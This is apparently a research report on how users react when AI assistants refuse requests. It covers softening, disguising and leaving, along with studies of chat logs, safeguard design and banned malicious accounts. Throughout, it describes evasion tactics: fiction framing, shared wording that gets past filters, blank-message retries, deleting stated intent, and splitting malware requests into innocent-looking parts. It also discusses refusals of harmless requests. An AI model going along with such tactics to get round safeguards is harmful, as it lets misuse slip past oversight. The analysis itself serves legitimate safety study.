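The posts under the new spellings were not milder. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), they discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. A filter that checked only for the original tags would have shown an improvement while some of the most worrying posts continued undetected.

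Despite the university's headline, this doesn't show that the ban made anyone worse. The most committed or most unwell users may have been the ones who bothered to learn the new spellings, and comparing them with everyone else can't distinguish that from a change in what the same people posted. The case does show that a community will disguise its language when a platform blocks the plain version, and that the disguised posts can be at least as severe. Instagram users also had to agree on spellings that other people would recognize, whereas someone who rewords a request to an assistant only needs the model to understand it.

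### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades under the name displacement. If the police or a property owner makes one crime harder, offenders may commit it elsewhere or in another way, or commit a different crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, lists five types of displacement.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for all five types in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This means changing a place or product to make crime harder or riskier, for example with better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or its opposite. The percentages below, reported by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, show how often checks for each type found signs of it.

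| Type of displacement | What a pickpocket might do | Nearest AI counterpart | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Work at a different hour | Repeating the request later | 36% |
| Target | Choose different victims | None | 33% |
| Offense | Take up shoplifting | Softening, if the new crime is less serious | 26% |
| Place | Move to another district | Exit | 23% |
| Tactics | Distract victims instead of robbing inattentive ones | Disguise | 22% |

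Across all types, displacement appeared 26% of the time and the opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, appeared 27% of the time. Diffusion means that crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders were unsure how far it reached. For place, diffusion appeared 37% of the time and displacement 23%. With AI, diffusion would mean that a user who is refused once also drops related requests that the assistant would have answered.

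These figures are useful mainly for correcting the belief that offenders always find another way. The 26% is the share of checks whose results were consistent with displacement, however small, not the share of offenders who switched or of prevented crimes that happened anyway. When displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime, but that comparison wasn't possible for most of the evaluations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that many of the studies had weak designs.

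The review left out studies of targeted police tactics, so it doesn't give a base rate for policing. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed those studies in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* to see whether crime moved to nearby areas or fell there too. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, concluded that displacement was not common. Both reviews were about crime moving to other places, which corresponds to exit, so neither gives a rate for disguise.

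Disguise is probably the type of displacement that researchers miss most often. A burglary in the next neighborhood still appears in police records as a burglary, but a change of method may leave no trace. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) notes that some changes of tactics are minor and that displacement is generally hard to detect. The 22% figure for tactics could therefore be too low. It also comes from crimes with victims who can report them, whereas a well-disguised request to an assistant may leave nobody who knows that anything happened.

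### Why a refusal is more like a deletion

An explicit refusal tells users that they have been refused and withholds what they wanted, so it resembles a deleted Facebook comment more than a demoted YouTube video. Facebook users changed their behavior when a comment was deleted with a warning, but not when one was hidden. The null results for hidden content on Facebook and Nextdoor are therefore weak evidence that refused users will carry on as before.

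If the Facebook result carries over to AI assistants, users should send fewer flagged requests after being refused. A company that saw this drop in its logs would still not know how many users had given up their harmful aim and how many had found wording that avoided a flag.

The penalties differ, too. A Facebook user who broke the rules again could lose the right to post for a day, which is a reason to avoid even borderline posts. A chatbot user whose rewording fails often loses only the time it took to type, so rewording may be more common after a refusal than after a deleted comment.

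## How could a refusal lead to a milder request?

A refusal can make later requests milder in four ways. The user may learn which wordings the assistant will answer, accept a milder task that the assistant suggests, or copy wording that worked for someone else. Users who make the bluntest requests may also leave, which makes the remaining requests milder on average. The evidence for all four is indirect and comes mainly from companies' descriptions of their systems, tests of models, and mathematical work on how people respond to automated rules.

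### Demotion and refusal side by side

Some AI safeguards fall between demotion and refusal. One example is the visible switch from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. The table compares this switch with YouTube's demotion, an ordinary refusal, and the hidden limits on AI development requests that Anthropic withdrew within days.

| | YouTube demotion | Explicit refusal | Visible switch to a weaker model | Hidden weakening |
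|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who finds out** | Nobody directly | The user | The user | Nobody directly |
| **How soon** | Creators may notice falling view counts over days or weeks | Seconds | Seconds | Users may never notice |
| **Can the person retry at once?** | No, a creator has to make another video | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with little reason to |
| **What other people see** | They come across the video less often | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

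Tom can test ten wordings in ten minutes, and software can test far more. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking-related task with Fable 5 and could restart or rewind whenever a check blocked it.

Companies that build their own products on Fable 5 get something closer to a refusal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the default for these developers is a block with a machine-readable category giving the reason. They can program their software to retry or switch models. The developer always learns about the block, but the person using the product may not.

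A refusal is also private, whereas demotion works by changing what other people see. Nobody else sees Tom's failed request, so he risks no embarrassment by trying again, but other users can't learn from his attempts unless he tells them.

### When milder wording pays

A simple model shows when Tom would gain from rewording. Suppose each wording has this payoff for him:

payoff = value × usefulness × (1 − refusal rate) − effort

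Value is how much he wants the full answer, here 10. Usefulness is the share of that value he would get from an answer to a particular wording. His blunt request for fake posts has a usefulness of 1 and takes no effort. The softened request, for a harsh but truthful review, has a usefulness of 0.7 and takes 1 unit of effort. Exit, which might mean paying a freelancer, is worth 3.

| Refusal rates | Blunt | Softened | Exit | Best choice |
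|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 10 | 6 | 3 | Blunt |
| Blunt 90%, softened 30% | 1 | 3.9 | 3 | Softened |
| Blunt 90%, softened 60% | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | Exit |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that refusing blunt requests is not enough to produce softening. The assistant also has to answer softened requests fairly often. Here, softening beats exit only if the assistant refuses fewer than about 43% of them.

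Tom's choice also depends on his alternatives. If other chatbots and freelancers also turned him down, exit might be worth only 1, and he would soften his request even at a 60% refusal rate. Stricter rules at one company could therefore lead users to soften more requests at another.

The formula also assumes the choice is final, but a refused user can usually try again. Suppose Tom can send the softened request and still hire the freelancer if it fails. At a 60% refusal rate, this plan is worth 3.6 (0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 − 1), which is more than hiring the freelancer right away. With this option, softening is worth trying as long as the assistant refuses fewer than 75% of softened requests. Easy retries, which demotion doesn't offer, make softening more likely.

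Since Tom loses nothing by sending the blunt request, he should send it before the softened one. The company's records would then show a blunt request, a refusal and a milder request. But if softened requests were refused 30% of the time and a refused blunt request carried a penalty of more than about 0.6, perhaps because Tom feared losing his account, he would do better to start with the softened version. He would still be asking for something milder because of the company's refusals, but the records would show no refusal before the milder request.

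Anthropic charges for some blocked Fable 5 requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards." The charge applies when its biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model) or AI development checks block a request before any output. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 200-token question would cost a fifth of a cent. The charge might deter someone who sends thousands of long test prompts, but it would hardly affect Tom.

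### Unread books and real improvements

Computer scientists study this kind of behavior as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant can then change his input, at a cost, to get it accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes the change if it costs less than 2.

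Their opening example is a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Children whose parents own many books tend to succeed, so the school could count books. But once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A classifier that anticipated how spammers would change their messages outperformed a standard one, even when spammers adapted only a little. A spammer can get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but the message then loses its purpose. Tom faces a similar tradeoff, since milder wording is more likely to get through but may get him less of what he wants.

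The unread books are like a disguised request, because the child is no better prepared than before. Softening a request is different, because an assistant that helps Tom with a truthful review has not made a mistake. A company that treated every reworded request as an evasion would punish people who had settled for a milder request.

Jury's best response to gaming is often a stricter standard. The school could require more books than it otherwise would, so that buying enough to qualify costs too much. But honest applicants would then have to meet the higher standard too. Anthropic's biology classifier has a similar drawback. Anthropic explains that the classifier includes a safety margin, which blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

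Some groups may also find it easier than others to game a classifier, as *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) points out. A practiced scammer could find acceptable wording faster than a nurse with an urgent question about poisons. A stricter filter would then stop more nurses than scammers.

### What users can learn from a refusal

Hardt and colleagues write that keeping a classifier secret is "not a robust solution," partly because outsiders can often work out its rule from its decisions. Each refusal is one such decision, although some reveal more than others. In tests by Li and colleagues, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's rules, and 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

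If an assistant tells Tom that it won't spread false claims about a real person, he knows to leave out Dana's name. If it says only "I can't help with that," he has to guess whether the problem is the name, the accusation or the number of posts. Withholding explanations would also make it harder for innocent users to reword requests that were wrongly refused.

Users can also draw the wrong lesson from a refusal, because refusal training can teach a model to refuse requests that contain certain harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from the requests they used for refusal training while keeping the rest of the wording. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely." GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request three times, moving further from the original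 each time.

Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused under 4% of the harmless requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, it refused 71%. When the requests were paraphrased, it still refused 71% of the closest rewrites, 64% of the next closest, and 45% of the most distant, such as a question about how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment."

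All these requests were harmless, so the drop in refusals had nothing to do with the user's aim. This is indirect evidence that a refused user can get an answer by using wording less like the training examples, whether or not the request becomes less harmful. Xue and colleagues trained small models for the experiment, so the percentages may be quite different for commercial assistants. The rewrites least like the training examples were also vaguer, and a vague question tends to get a less useful answer.

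What users learn from refusals can go out of date. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to another model after the company's August 2026 update. Someone who had learned in June to avoid almost any mention of biology would have been more cautious than necessary after the update.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied what happens when people know only a decision-maker's old rules. In their model, keeping the current rule secret can cause the decision-maker to make many more mistakes. People who know the current rule, and know they can't satisfy it, have no reason to change their input, so the decision-maker sees the original. People who are guessing may change their input anyway, and the decision-maker then sees only the altered version, which could have come from many different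 originals.

This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the decision-maker learns the truth after every decision. Anthropic rarely learns whether a question about a virus came from a student or a terrorist. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that hiding the rule would stop people from rewording. They might reword more often and less accurately, so that a company could learn little about what people originally wanted, even from the requests it refused.

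Anthropic faced this choice with the hidden limits on Fable 5. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," which takes time. It could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner. But hidden safeguards give innocent users bad answers and no way to know why, and Anthropic apologized for making the wrong tradeoff.

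### When the assistant suggests the milder request

A user may not need to work out a milder wording at all. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, explicitly rewards the model for finding something safe to offer. Yuan and colleagues first trained the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and receives a score for each:

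reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to Tom's request would score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An offer to help with a truthful review might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Over many such examples, the model learns to make such offers.

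GPT-5 declined to give currents and resistances in its reply to the fireworks question, even though the question was the milder of the two wordings and o3 had answered it in full. It then offered to write a checklist for the equipment supplier or a circuit template without numbers. A user can make a milder request just by accepting one of these offers.

In the payoff model, such an offer removes the effort of rewording and most of the risk of another refusal. Tom would prefer the offer to his own softened request if it were worth more than 3.9, or about 40% of the answer he wanted. This may make softening more common than with bare refusals. Disguise also becomes less rewarding, because the AI limits the detail in its answer even when the wording seems innocent.

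Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's safe replies scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scored 1, and concrete alternatives could score 3. The two models were similarly safe overall, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues graded the models' replies and did not study whether users took up the alternatives.

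Answers can also become less harmful without any change in the requests. Among unsafe replies to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in many ways besides safety training, so that training may not explain the whole gap. But the users' wording was the same for both models, so the milder material came from the system, as it did when YouTube filled freed recommendation slots with other videos.

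OpenAI's policy still gives users a reason to hide their intent. GPT-5 is allowed to give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but it should refuse even that if the user states a clear intent to cause harm. The easiest edit for someone planning a theft is to delete the sentence about the plan. This makes the request less overt, but the overview is just as useful to them.

Other companies' assistants also suggest alternatives, but Li and colleagues found that models were least likely to suggest one when the request concerned sexual or violent harm. Earlier research they cite found that users considered brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that redirected them. People may therefore be more willing to continue after a redirection, though how they rate a reply is weak evidence of what they will ask next.

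### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Anthropic's practice of switching flagged requests to a weaker model is the closest current counterpart to demotion, because the user can still get an answer but not the best one available. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8.

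Switching flagged requests to a weaker model could lead to less rewording than refusing them would. Suppose the weaker model's answer is half as useful as Fable 5's, and the checks flag 90% of blunt requests and 30% of softened ones. The blunt request is then worth 5.5 to the user and the softened one 4.95, because even a flagged request gets the weaker answer. With outright refusals, the blunt request was worth 1 and the softened one 3.9. In this example, the blunt request is worth more than the softened one whenever the weaker answer is worth more than about 42% of the full one.

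The calculation holds only if the weaker model answers. Opus has its own safeguards and can also refuse, leaving the user where a refusal from Fable 5 would have. Someone who needs Fable 5's stronger abilities would gain little from the weaker model's answer and would still have reason to edit the message and try again. The switch therefore probably does more to prevent rewording by people with ordinary questions than by these users, who worry Anthropic most.

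Anthropic has kept the arrangement in later models. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 describes the same division between a restricted public model and a less restricted version called Mythos. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 also pass a narrow set of risky requests to a less capable model or block them.

OpenAI also still uses refusals. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first.

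Both companies have special access programs for some professionals. A biologist with approved access has less need to reword a legitimate question. As more professionals join, a larger share of reworded requests could be harmful.

### Wording that spreads

Users can also learn from one another. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that soon after Fable 5's release, examples of what set off its filters were "already proliferating online." Many people presumably posted them to complain about false alarms, but the examples also help someone looking for wording that gets past the filters.

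Sharing templates probably encourages disguise more than it encourages softening. Tom's story about a novel with a crooked accountant would get him everything he wanted from the blunt request, so its usefulness is 1. If the assistant refuses it 30% of the time, it is worth 7 minus the effort of inventing it. If that effort is 4, the disguise is worth 3, and Tom prefers the softened request at 3.9. If someone posts a template that he can copy for an effort of 0.5, the disguise is worth 6.5, so he would choose it instead. Some people may soften their requests only because they can't think of a good disguise, and a shared template would give them one.

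Companies read the same posts, and they can close a loophole as easily as they can fix a false alarm. Understanding AI found that Fable 5 stopped flagging the question "What is protein?" within days of its release. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known techniques for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. With or without them, the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits or evading defenses.

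This result suggests that well-known tricks soon stop working where a company has concentrated its defenses. It is weak evidence about wording that spreads in small groups, or about Tom's fake reviews, which are very different from the hacking requests tested. Outside researchers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, but didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

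Shared wording can also reach people the assistant has never refused. If Tom reads about the novel trick before he first opens the chatbot, his first request will already be disguised. The disguise arose because the assistant refused someone else, but Tom's record doesn't show that refusal.

### When blunt askers leave

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests a week on a sensitive subject, of which 20 are blunt and 80 are mild. It begins refusing the blunt ones, and the people who sent 15 of them leave. Of the 85 requests that remain, 80 are mild, so the mild share rises from 80% to 94% even though nobody has reworded a request.

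If those 15 people had stayed and reworded their requests, 95 out of 100 would now be mild. A researcher who had only the percentages could hardly distinguish this 95% from the 94% that results when they leave. Counts are more informative, because the number of mild requests stays at 80 if people leave but rises to 95 if they reword. Counts can still mislead if 15 new users arrive with mild questions in the same week as the departures, because the totals would then be the same as if the blunt users had reworded.

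The users who leave are also probably the ones who most need the harmful part of an answer. Suppose a softened answer is only 0.3 times as useful as the blunt one to such a user. At a 30% refusal rate, softening his request is worth 1.1 to him and leaving is worth 3, so he leaves, while Tom, who can make do with a harsh review, stays. The remaining requests could then become less severe as well as less overt, although the users with the most harmful aims have only moved to another system.

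Switching models can create a similar effect within one company's records. After Anthropic moves a flagged conversation to Opus, the conversation stays there unless the user switches back. An analyst who looked only at the messages Fable 5 answered would miss much of what flagged users asked next, so the requests of Fable 5's users would seem milder than they were.

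## What do users do after an assistant refuses?

Tom's choices so far have been based on invented payoffs, but Kireyev's *RAW* analyzes 354,127 real conversations with 15 models. In most conversations where the model's first reply was a refusal, the user sent nothing more. Most of those who did write again kept asking for the same thing. This is direct evidence about whether people continue after a refusal, but only indirect evidence about whether they switch to milder requests.

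### Who is in the logs

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a research website where visitors could try 25 models. WildChat comes from free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, ran on OpenAI's models. Users agreed to let the institute publish what they typed. Kireyev's WildChat data run from April 2023 to July 2025 and include the harmful conversations that the ordinary public release leaves out.

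Neither site had typical users. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), people used the LMSYS site to probe and compare models, and tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early. Requests could therefore become milder later in a conversation even if the model never refused. The 777,453 English conversations also average fewer than two user messages each, so there is little chance to see users change their requests.

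WildChat users needed no account and faced looser limits on how much they could send. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests this may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted to push the model with prohibited content. Both collections probably overstate how often ordinary users persist after a refusal.

### Letting chance do the sorting

Kireyev checked whether the user in each conversation sent another message, even a blank one, after the model's first reply. An AI judge labeled each first reply as a refusal or not. The analysis covered only prompts that scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for violence, hate and similar content on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmless prompts score almost zero, so even this low threshold removes most of them.

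For example, one user asked GPT-4-Turbo for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotizes her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused and the user left. The same prompt appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Since the prompt was identical, the difference came from randomness in how the model generates text.

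Few prompts have exact duplicates, so Kireyev also trained statistical models on the content and moderation score of every prompt. They predict how likely the assistant was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue if it answered. Each conversation then adds one number to the estimate:

after a refusal: (Y − m) ÷ p

after an answer: −[e ÷ (1 − e)] × (Y − m) ÷ p

Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not, m is the predicted chance of another message after an answer, e is the predicted chance of a refusal, and p is the share of the group's conversations in which the model refused.

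For the refused *Encanto* request, m was 0.293 and p was 0.1632. The user left, so the conversation adds (0 − 0.293) ÷ 0.1632, or about −1.8. In the one conversation where the model answered, the user also left, although the predicted chance of staying was 37%. That suggests the predictions are too high for prompts like this one, so this conversation adds about +2.2. The average over all 36,410 conversations in the group is −0.134, which means a refusal made users 13.4 percentage points less likely to send another message.

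The method assumes that refused and answered conversations with similar prompts differ only in the refusal. It would fail if, for example, persistent users favored wording that affected whether the assistant refused, and the statistical models didn't account for it. In six of the 13 groups with precise estimates, a hidden difference like this would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal to overturn a matched comparison.

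### How many people stopped

Kireyev divided the data into 19 groups, each containing one model's conversations from one source. Of the 13 groups with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed a clear drop in re-engagement (the share of users who sent another message), ranging from 3 to 17 percentage points. The first two columns below are rough calculations from Kireyev's analysis of labeling errors.

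| Model | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 34% | 17% | −17.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 version | 28% | 14% | −13.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | −11.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 version | 31% | 21% | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general WildChat sample | 18% | 10% | −7.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | −7.1 |
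| GPT-4o, extra sample of risky prompts | 10% | 7% | −2.9 |

For the two oldest OpenAI models in the table, a refusal cut the number of people who continued by about half. But most users would have left after one reply anyway, so counting everyone who left after a refusal as someone it stopped would greatly overstate the effect.

The other six groups showed no distinguishable effect, for different reasons. GPT-4.1-mini's estimate was a precise −0.2 points, but only about 2% of its users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower that share. For GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, the estimate was −4.9 points, with a confidence interval from −11.5 to +1.8, which is compatible with a sizable drop or with none.

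Some of the seven clear results are also less secure than others. When Kireyev relabeled the replies with a different AI judge, the estimate for Vicuna-13b shrank to −1.8 points and was no longer significant. The results for the three GPT-4 versions held up.

GPT-4o appears twice in the table because Kireyev measured it on two samples of WildChat. Re-engagement with the same version of the model fell by 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other, so the effect depends partly on who is asking. An estimate from enthusiasts on a free website may not apply to people who use an assistant at work.

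The method also works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that there were few comparable conversations in which it answered, so Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results. An assistant with very consistent filters would pose the same problem.

### What the others wrote next

An AI judge then sorted all 3,046 follow-up messages that users sent after a refusal in the 13 groups, along with 2,000 sent after an answer. The table's last column is a rough calculation based on the 22,242 refusals in those groups.

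| What the user did next | Share of non-blank messages after a refusal | Share of non-blank messages after an answer | Per 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing | – | – | 86 |
| Sent a blank message | – | – | 2 |
| Retried or rephrased the request | 58% | 83% | 7 |
| Escalated, with manipulation, threats or other attempts to defeat the refusal | 20% | 6.5% | 2 |
| Changed the subject | 10% | 8% | 1 |
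| Complained without retrying | 8% | 1% | 1 |
| Other, including thanks and small talk | 4% | 2% | Less than 1 |

Users repeated their request in 58% of follow-ups after a refusal and in an even larger share after an answer, because people normally follow an answer by refining what they asked for. Both asking for a shorter poem and trying to reverse a refusal count as repeating a request, so the 58% is not the share of people whom refusals taught to rephrase.

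Escalation is more informative because it was three times as common after a refusal. Part of this gap could arise if casual users leave when the model refuses and determined ones stay.

By a rough calculation from Kireyev's figures, slightly more than 1 in 100 refused users would have escalated if the model had answered, compared with about 2.3 in 100 who did after the refusal. The first figure assumes that 6.5% of the roughly 19 in 100 who would have continued after an answer would have escalated. Escalation therefore seems to have become more common among all refused users, not only among those who continued. However, Kireyev did not match the answered conversations in this count to the refused ones. The refused conversations tended to start with riskier prompts, so those users may have been more likely to escalate whatever the model did.

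Most of the blank messages came from GPT-3.5-turbo users on WildChat, who sent them to make the model try again. In a spot check, Kireyev found that the new answer often contained what the model had just refused to provide. When retrying takes almost no effort and often works, users have little reason to make their wording milder.

This was also the only one of the 13 groups with a sizable positive estimate, with re-engagement 8.2 points higher after a refusal. The confidence interval was wide, from −5.9 to +22.2, because many conversations came from the same people. When Kireyev compared refused conversations only with answered ones from other users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. The extra messages seem to have come from persistent individuals rather than from anything about GPT-3.5.

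The length of a refusal may also affect whether users re-engage. In the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo group, short refusals reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, although the confidence intervals overlap. GPT-3.5's refusals were mostly a single stock sentence. The estimated increase in re-engagement for that group came entirely from the shorter refusals, which users could dismiss most quickly before trying again.

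### Where Tom's milder request would be counted

Suppose Tom writes again after the refusal. If he repeats his request for fake posts word for word, the judge classifies it as retrying or rephrasing. If he asks for a harsh but truthful review, that could count as a rephrasing or a new subject, and his story about a novelist could count as a rephrasing or an escalation. Softened and disguised requests are therefore spread across several categories, each of which also contains other messages.

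Retries, escalations and new subjects together followed about 10 in every 100 refusals, so at most about 10 in 100 refusals could have led to a milder request in the user's next message. The true figure must be lower, since some people repeated the same request and others moved on to something unrelated.

That ceiling applies only to the next message in the same conversation. If Tom closed the window and started a new conversation, Kireyev would have recorded him as someone who left. In the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo group, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. When Kireyev paired refused prompts with near-identical answered ones in the three largest WildChat groups, both prompts came from the same address in roughly 80% of the pairs. People evidently submitted nearly the same text in several conversations, though the pairs don't show whether the refusal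 came before the answer.

The pairing would also have missed most milder versions. It required the two prompts to have moderation scores within 0.01 of each other, so that chance would be the only important difference between them. If Tom's rewording lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.05, his two requests would not have been paired. The limit is sensible for measuring re-engagement, but it excludes the change that a study of softening or disguise would need to find.

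*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses finer categories, but for simulated conversations. It starts with requests that seem harmful but have an innocent purpose, then scripts what the user does after an unhelpful reply. The scripts distinguish rephrasing the same intent, asking again while stressing an innocent purpose, and pushing back without adding anything new. Applying these categories to real logs would split up the 58%, but it still couldn't separate a toxicologist who explains her job from Tom with his novel, since both stress an innocent purpose.

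No known study of chat logs has coded whether users' messages are milder after a refusal. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines how WildChat users phrase requests on any subject, which shows that wording can be studied at this scale. Other researchers could combine this kind of analysis with the labels Kireyev has released, which show which replies were refusals.

The age of the logs is harder to fix. Open datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months, according to the page for *sharetrawl*, a collection of conversations that users shared publicly. WildChat ends in July 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, so Kireyev's results don't cover any OpenAI models trained this way to offer milder alternatives.

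### Votes and ratings

Other research measures how people feel about refusals, which is weaker evidence about what they do next. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where a user sends a prompt to two models and picks the better reply. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time; the rest were ties or losses. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

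Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live data, did better, at 16%, so users seem to dislike something about ethical refusals beyond the missing answer. Pasch suggests that users can take an ethical refusal as a judgment of their motives. If they feel insulted, they might complain or leave instead of calmly rephrasing as they would after a technical refusal, but votes can't show whether this happens.

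Seventy percent of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal had no flag from OpenAI's moderation tool. Pasch found that these were often low-stakes requests, such as those involving lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Some may have been harmful requests in disguise, since the tool can also miss those that are mildly worded. But much of the frustration in these votes probably comes from people who meant no harm, like the fan of *Encanto*.

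Refusals won slightly more often with voters when the tool had flagged the prompt (11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts). Longer refusals also did better.

Chatbot Arena is not well suited to studying rewording, because a user refused by one model often has the other model's answer on the same screen and can easily leave. Pasch also left out about 7,500 comparisons with more than one exchange, partly because users in them might have been refining their requests or trying to get around a refusal. Softened or disguised requests could have appeared only in those comparisons.

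In the controlled study *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 Americans neutral-sounding questions and a motive to imagine for asking them. One participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, while another might ask for the same jokes in order to offend people. Each participant then rated eight prewritten replies (3,840 ratings in total), which ranged from a bare refusal to a full answer.

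People liked full answers best, whichever motive they had been given. Partial compliance, a reply with general information but no usable detail, came second. It lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Refusals with an explanation and refusals with a suggested alternative fell between those two.

If real users react the same way, more of them may stay in the conversation after a vague answer than after an outright refusal. A vague answer could also give them less reason to reword their requests, as could the hidden weakening that Anthropic tried and withdrew.

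But the participants were only playing a part. Someone pretending to want offensive jokes has no reason to mind if the jokes are bland, whereas Tom would notice at once that he had no fake posts. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in their roles, and each exchange ended after one reply, so nobody could ask again.

Explanations may also lose their value with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies from an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, so they were closer to Pasch's technical refusals than to the ones Tom received. Still, the result suggests that Zheng and colleagues' ratings may not apply to someone who has tried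 five wordings in a row and received five polite explanations.

Refusals may also influence which assistant people choose and what they ask it. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted an economic model of both choices to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. In the economic model, proprietary assistants could gain market share if every company had to apply the same rules. This is consistent with users often leaving assistants that have strict rules, but the votes don't show whether any individual user switched.

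## Do banned accounts show a move to innocuous-looking requests?

Spies, scammers and malware developers have more reason to keep trying after a refusal than most people in public chat logs, who lose little when an assistant turns them down. AI companies publish reports on some of the ones they catch and ban. These reports contain many innocuous-looking requests, and in a few cases a disguised request clearly followed a refusal. This is direct evidence that determined users sometimes respond this way, but it doesn't show how often they do. Many of the other requests would probably have looked innocuous without a refusal.

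### Ordinary requests in harmful projects

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the malicious activity the company finds falls into a gray zone, with requests such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. In the hacking cases, ChatGPT consistently refused outright malicious requests. The banned users had generally made "otherwise innocuous requests" and probably used the answers maliciously elsewhere.

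In one of these cases, the refusals seem to have caused the innocuous requests. A Russian-speaking user with apparent ties to criminal groups ran several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, so the user typically asked for separate components, none of them malicious in itself, and probably assembled them afterwards.

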